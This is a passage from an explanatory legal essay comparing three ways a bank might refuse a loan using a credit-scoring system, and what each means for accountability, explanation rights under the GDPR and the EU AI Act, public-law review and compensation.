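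If accuracy were the only aim, an organisation with a clearly better system should usually stop people from overriding it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, however, the lending model that discriminated against women was right for 91.7% of applicants and the fair model for 84.5%, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would choose the discriminatory one. Someone has to decide that this is unacceptable, but the experiment suggests that the bank should do so when it chooses the model, rather than rely on its officers to correct the bias in individual applications.

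A system that is better on average can still be worse in unusual cases. The Berlin research institute HIIG studied credit lending and concluded that human judgment is indispensable there, particularly in ambiguous cases. The applicant with the disputed phone bill is one example. *Better together*, the article on fairness in the AI Act, describes a teacher who learns that a failing student has been caring for siblings, which better marking would not have revealed, and offers extra time.

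Review can also give the applicant a hearing and reasons she can understand, whether or not the outcome changes. The error counts don't include these benefits, and few of the experiments tried to measure them. They depend on the reviewer engaging with her, so they can't be used to defend the officer in version B.

A loan officer can review refusals meaningfully without being more accurate than the system across all of them. Suppose the system refuses 1,000 applicants, and ten of them should get their loans because they told the bank something the score could not take into account. An officer who overturns those ten refusals and leaves the rest alone has reviewed well, with an override rate of 1%.

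## What the choice means for accountability and contestability

Suppose the officer finds nine of those ten wrong refusals and misses the tenth. The tenth applicant will want to know who is accountable for the mistake and how she can get the refusal changed. For a bank customer, whether an AI system or a person made the decision has little effect on who is accountable but a large effect on how she can challenge it. Public authorities differ because a statute often specifies who must decide.

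### Who answers to the applicant

The bank is responsible for the refusal in versions A, B and C. As the controller, it must follow data protection law and be able to prove that it did, and it cannot pass that duty to its software or its officer. A scoring agency may also be responsible. If the bank bought the score of 38 and draws strongly on it, the score is the agency's own automated decision under SCHUFA.

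The provider of the scoring tool is harder for the applicant to hold to account, because the applicant has no contract with it and probably doesn't know its name. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, though, the provider must answer to the authorities for the tool's design, for example if officers have no way to reverse the effect of a score.

The provider may also have made the bank agree to bear the cost of any claims. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. It wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That will often be the provider, but only the bank can discover that its own software hides applicants' letters from its officers.

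The officer has very few legal duties to the applicant. The GDPR's duties fall on the bank, and the AI Act requires the bank to appoint competent overseers but gives those overseers no duties to the applicant. Still, an officer can lose their job over a bad refusal, and a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion may face a negligence claim.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having little control over what happened.

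One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generators, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

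Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident". Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to blaming them alone, because other people had designed the control room and set the conditions in which the operators worked.

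In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

In version B of the loan, the bank has a record of the officer's name and the time of the click, but the applicant's file doesn't include the target of 400 files a day. How much blame the officer deserves depends on much the same things that make an intervention meaningful. An officer who had the authority, training, documents and plenty of time, but refused the loan without looking at the file, deserves a good share of the blame, and much more than one who had 72 seconds per file. In the second case, the bank also can't credibly tell the regulator that a person decided.

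People also have the opposite worry, that nobody has to answer for a machine's decision. The legal duties fall on organisations, since a credit-scoring system cannot pay compensation, but in practice the worry is realistic. The bank's staff tell the applicant that the system refused her, and the agency replies, as SCHUFA did, that it only supplies information. She may then find nobody who can explain or change the refusal. A bank that automates refusals could prevent this by naming a manager who answers for the whole process, including the cut-off and the staffing, without pretending that the manager judged her case.

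### When a statute names the decision-maker

A bank can generally choose which of its staff or systems handles a loan, but a public authority acts under powers that legislation gives to a particular person or body. If software decides instead, there may be no valid decision.

In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales (2025) starts from the rule that a person whom legislation requires to make a decision should not hand it to someone else. English law relaxes this rule for ministers, whose officials may decide in their name under the *Carltona* doctrine, named after a 1943 case. Sales warns against assuming that the doctrine extends to automated systems, or that a power to delegate to a human includes a power to delegate to software. An authority should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to use AI for the decision. This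 question is unlikely to cause much trouble when an official is actively involved and uses AI as an aid, but it is serious when no official takes part in individual cases.

An official with discretion must also be willing to consider the individual case. English courts have already dealt with officials who rubber-stamped decisions, including a Home Secretary who approved other people's advice without deciding for himself. A housing official who signs a model's refusal without reading it would be in a similar position. Sales suggests that officials could lawfully use an automated system if they meet much the same conditions for meaningful oversight as European data protection authorities set in 2018.

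However, the effect of failing those conditions depends on the area of law. Under the GDPR, the applicant in version B gains the rights that go with a solely automated decision. In English public law, a similar decision by an authority may be unlawful, and a court can quash it.

Sales accepts some uses of automation. An authority may follow a general policy as long as it remains willing to hear why a case is exceptional, and software can apply a policy more consistently than a large staff. But Sales thinks AI is not yet well suited to the evaluation that phrases such as "of good character" require.

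Courts will also have to settle whether an automated output is a "decision" in the legal sense. In Pintarich, a 2018 Australian tax case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on a debt. The Federal Court held, by two judges to one, that the letter did not bind the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. The taxpayer would have been better off if the court had accepted that a computer could decide.

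### The duty to inquire

An official may decide personally and still know too little. English law addresses this through a duty to inquire, which comes from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council kept them and had little time to select pupils before the school year began. The Education Secretary thought this unreasonable, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered the council to carry out the old plan.

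The minister lost. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

Huq argues that the duty applies when officials use AI advice, and covers the system as well as the facts of the case. Suppose a housing tool marks a family as low priority. The official checks the family's income and number of children, but nobody at the council knows that the supplier tested the tool only on single adults. On Huq's argument, a council that relies heavily on the tool should find out whether it is suitable and reliable. The law firm Browne Jacobson likewise warns councils about relying on inputs whose origin, relevance or quality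 they cannot explain.

Sales gives a more detailed list of what a court should expect an official to have considered. The list includes whether the system's inputs have a justifiable link to the decision, how uncertain the link is between those inputs and the prediction, how accurate the system is in live use, and how much weight to give facts the system leaves out.

However, the duty is fairly weak. In a 2014 case about the reburial of King Richard III, the High Court held that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's choice. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the test is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, it may need information about the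 system's reliability to decide rationally.

That answer works well against a council that knew nothing about its tool, but less well against one that read the supplier's claim of 95% accuracy and inquired no further. A court might find that a reasonable council could have done the same. A court applying Craig's stricter approach would be more likely to find that inquiry inadequate.

The Tameside duty does not apply to the bank, but it is still useful for version C decisions by public authorities because it covers officials who examined the case themselves. A claimant who wins will usually get a fresh decision, not the outcome she wanted.

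### Compensation

An applicant who lost money because of a wrong refusal may want compensation more than a review. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will not help her much. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly including software such as AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. But it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that people do not use professionally. Its preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy.

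The directive matters more in medicine. Suppose a defective diagnostic tool misses a tumour and a doctor approves the result. The manufacturer remains fully liable to the patient even if someone else's act, such as the doctor's mistake, also contributed to the harm. The patient's claim against the manufacturer therefore depends little on whether the doctor studied the scan or approved the result without checking it. A court may also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply.

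A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims that depend on someone's fault, including claims for discrimination. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. National law governs these claims, and the person affected usually has to prove fault and causation while the company holds the evidence.

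The proposal would have treated versions A and C differently. Its preamble excluded harm that follows from a human assessment in which the AI system only gave advice, on the ground that people can trace such harm to the human as easily as if there had been no AI. The experiments with doctors and wrong advice make that reasoning doubtful. An officer may not know how much the score influenced the refusal, and the applicant doesn't. The proposal would not have covered the applicant in version C, so she lost little in that version when the Commission withdrew it.

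The GDPR provides some compensation in all three versions. Article 82 covers financial and non-financial harm caused by a breach, and a controller escapes liability only by proving that it was not responsible. The applicant must still prove a breach, and an officer who reads the file lawfully but misjudges it may not have committed one.

### The right to an explanation

Most applicants want the decision changed. Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides rights to obtain human intervention and to contest an automated refusal, but these rights don't guarantee an applicant the loan, and they're hard to use if she doesn't know why the bank refused her.

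The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a protected trade secret meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

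In October 2019, an Austrian court held that the company had neither given CK meaningful information nor justified withholding it. The company had told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. When CK challenged that refusal, the Vienna administrative court noticed that the score disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment actually used had found her unable to pay €10 a month.

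The Vienna court's expert thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that CK could check all this.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't use the system's complexity as an excuse. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the one the operator received.

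The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the applicant that her two missed payments lowered her score by nine points and that without them she would have scored 47, above the cut-off of 45. She would then know to send proof that she won the dispute with the phone company.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Peter Douglas (2025), a bioethicist at Monash University, doubts that a right to explanation can work for complex models. With a simple decision tree, a bank can trace how an applicant's income and debts led it to refuse a loan. With a more complex model, the bank has to use methods that approximate the model's reasoning, so the explanation may be wrong or inspire misplaced trust. Douglas would therefore limit full automation to models whose workings people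 can follow.

This is a good objection to an account of *why* the model gave a score, but it is weaker against the Court's suggestion, because the bank can change one entry, rerun the model and report the new score without approximating anything. The answer could still mislead her if the bank changed an unhelpful entry, such as her age.

The Court held that a company cannot simply refuse to explain a decision because the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies where an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this because the interests must be balanced case by case.

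This is better than leaving the decision to the company, but the procedure may be slow. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after CK won the first ruling in Austria, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

### How human involvement can remove rights

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of this explanation is to help people use their rights under Article 22(3). The GDPR guarantees information about the logic involved "at least" for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. A bank may explain other decisions in the same way, but this guarantee does not clearly require it to.

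So if the bank moves from version A to version C, the applicant gains a person who reads her file but loses her guaranteed rights under Article 22 to an explanation of the logic, a human reviewer and a chance to contest the refusal. Huq points out that people in the UK lose the Article 22C safeguards in the same way, even if AI materially influenced the decision. A careful reading of the file can therefore take these rights away or fulfil them, depending on whether it happens before or after the decision.

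Article 22 protects the 380 job applicants whose files nobody opened, but not the 14 whom the recruiter read about and turned down. This is a strange result, because the 14 ranked higher but have fewer rights to challenge the outcome.

This arrangement is defensible because the special rights make up for the absence of a person, and the applicant in version C already had a human officer. Banks refused loans for generations without having to offer a second opinion. It would also be odd to give her more rights because her officer looked at a score than she would have had if the officer had relied on a hunch.

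But even if a person reads her file, she may still be unable to respond to what is in it. The officer may never have seen her letter about the phone bill, and she cannot correct that if she does not know which facts counted against her. She also can't tell from the refusal letter whether her case was version B or version C, and the bank has a strong incentive to describe it as version C.

Proper review is expensive, so a bank has little reason to adopt it just to avoid requests for review. Paying ten officers to decide every refusal would save nothing compared with paying one to handle the requests. The bank would save money by having one officer click through all the refusals, as in version B. Regulators already reject that practice, so the main problem is proving that it happened.

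A rule that gave people rights whenever AI had contributed to a serious decision would avoid much of this dispute. The Consumer Credit Directive already gives such rights for many loans, and the AI Act gives a right to an explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person may obtain an explanation when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply. The article doesn't contain the word "solely", so it covers versions A, B and C.

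The bank must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. In version C, it might write that its tool scored the applicant 38 and that an officer then read her file and refused because of two missed payments. In version B, an honest bank would have to write that the officer confirmed the score without opening the file. The article may be useful partly because few banks will want to admit this.

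Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so in version A that right comes mainly from the GDPR. The account of the AI system's "role" that Article 86 requires may also be less detailed than the explanation CK won, because it need not show how different data would have changed the score. The article gives the applicant no right to have anyone reconsider the refusal. She can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems, but a complaint is not an appeal against the bank's decision.

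It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the amended version of the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the provisions with a later date. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk.

The right probably exists in law but has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027, because a listed system becomes high-risk only through the postponed rules, which also contain the exemptions. An applicant could argue that the list in Annex III already exists and plainly includes her bank's tool, but the bank has the better argument because those rules are postponed.

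### Ordinary data rights and appeals

The rest of the GDPR applies regardless of who made the decision. The applicant in version C can ask for a copy of her data, and the Court's reasoning in CK's case supports including the credit profile, so she should be able to see the 38. She can have wrong data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding that she won the dispute over the missed payments. She can complain to the data protection authority or sue. She can sometimes object to the processing, but not if the bank's legal basis is her consent or contractual necessity.

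These rights help with wrong facts but do little about poor judgment. If every entry is correct but the officer gave too much weight to an overdraft, the applicant has nothing to correct. Even when she gets the missed payments corrected, the GDPR does not expressly require the bank to reconsider her loan application.

For most consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive now fills much of that gap. The 14 job applicants have no equivalent. Unless they can show discrimination or some other breach, they will mostly have to rely on Article 86 once it can be used.

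People affected by public decisions often have better ways to contest them. In the UK, someone refused a benefit can usually ask the department to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can re-examine the facts and substitute its own decision. This is stronger protection than Article 22(3), which leaves the review to the organisation that made the decision. The appeal is available whether an official or a system refused the claim, so the classification matters much less for these claimants.

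Where there is no such appeal, a claimant may need judicial review, in which a court normally considers whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was right. Sales explains why judicial review suits automated decisions badly. Courts usually rely on authorities' duty of candour to explain the relevant facts, rather than ordering them to disclose documents. But a claimant may need the system's code and an expert to interpret it within a short time limit, and the court may have to restrict commercially sensitive material to a small group. It is also uncertain whether a claimant must prove that the whole system is flawed. She shouldn't have to if her complaint is that the authority ignored one relevant letter.

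English public bodies also have no general duty to give reasons. Where a specific duty applies, courts are reluctant to accept new reasons produced after a challenge. Sales would have courts be somewhat more flexible with automated systems, which may not be able to give reasons immediately, but still examine later reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot explain why the system reached its result.

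A review of AI and public law on Mondaq reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, will recommend a legal framework for automated decisions by public bodies. The Commission acknowledges that it is still unclear whether an authority may lawfully use automation to carry out a particular statutory function.

Freedom of information requests are another way to find out how a public system works. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) summarises *Hurfurt*, a tribunal case involving the UK's benefits department, in which there was a strong public interest in disclosure even though the decisions were not fully automated. These requests can reveal what a system does in general, but not what happened in a particular claimant's case.

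### The loan in versions A, B and C

The bank faces the most legal trouble in version B. If it believed that its officer made the decision, it probably never told the applicant about an automated decision or arranged a proper review. If a regulator or court then finds that the officer's click does not count as human involvement, the bank has made a solely automated decision without the required safeguards. The table assumes that EU law applies, that the loan falls under the Consumer Credit Directive, and that the bank calculates its own scores.

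| | Version A: automatic refusal, review on request | Version B: officer clicks without reading | Version C: officer reads the file and may lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The bank; the provider answers to authorities for the tool's design | The same as in version A; the bank may try to blame the officer | The same as in version A; the officer may answer to the bank for careless work |
| What the bank must explain | How it actually used her data to reach the result | The same as in version A, although the bank may deny it | How the automated assessment worked, under the Consumer Credit Directive; probably from December 2027, the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
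| Who reviews | A person at the bank with power to lend, if she asks | A person who examines the case properly, if she asks | The bank, if she asks, under the Consumer Credit Directive but not Article 22 |
| What remedy follows | A fresh look at the refusal; compensation if a breach of the GDPR harmed her | The same as in version A, with a stronger claim that the bank breached Article 22 | A fresh look at the refusal; correction of wrong data; compensation only if there was a breach |
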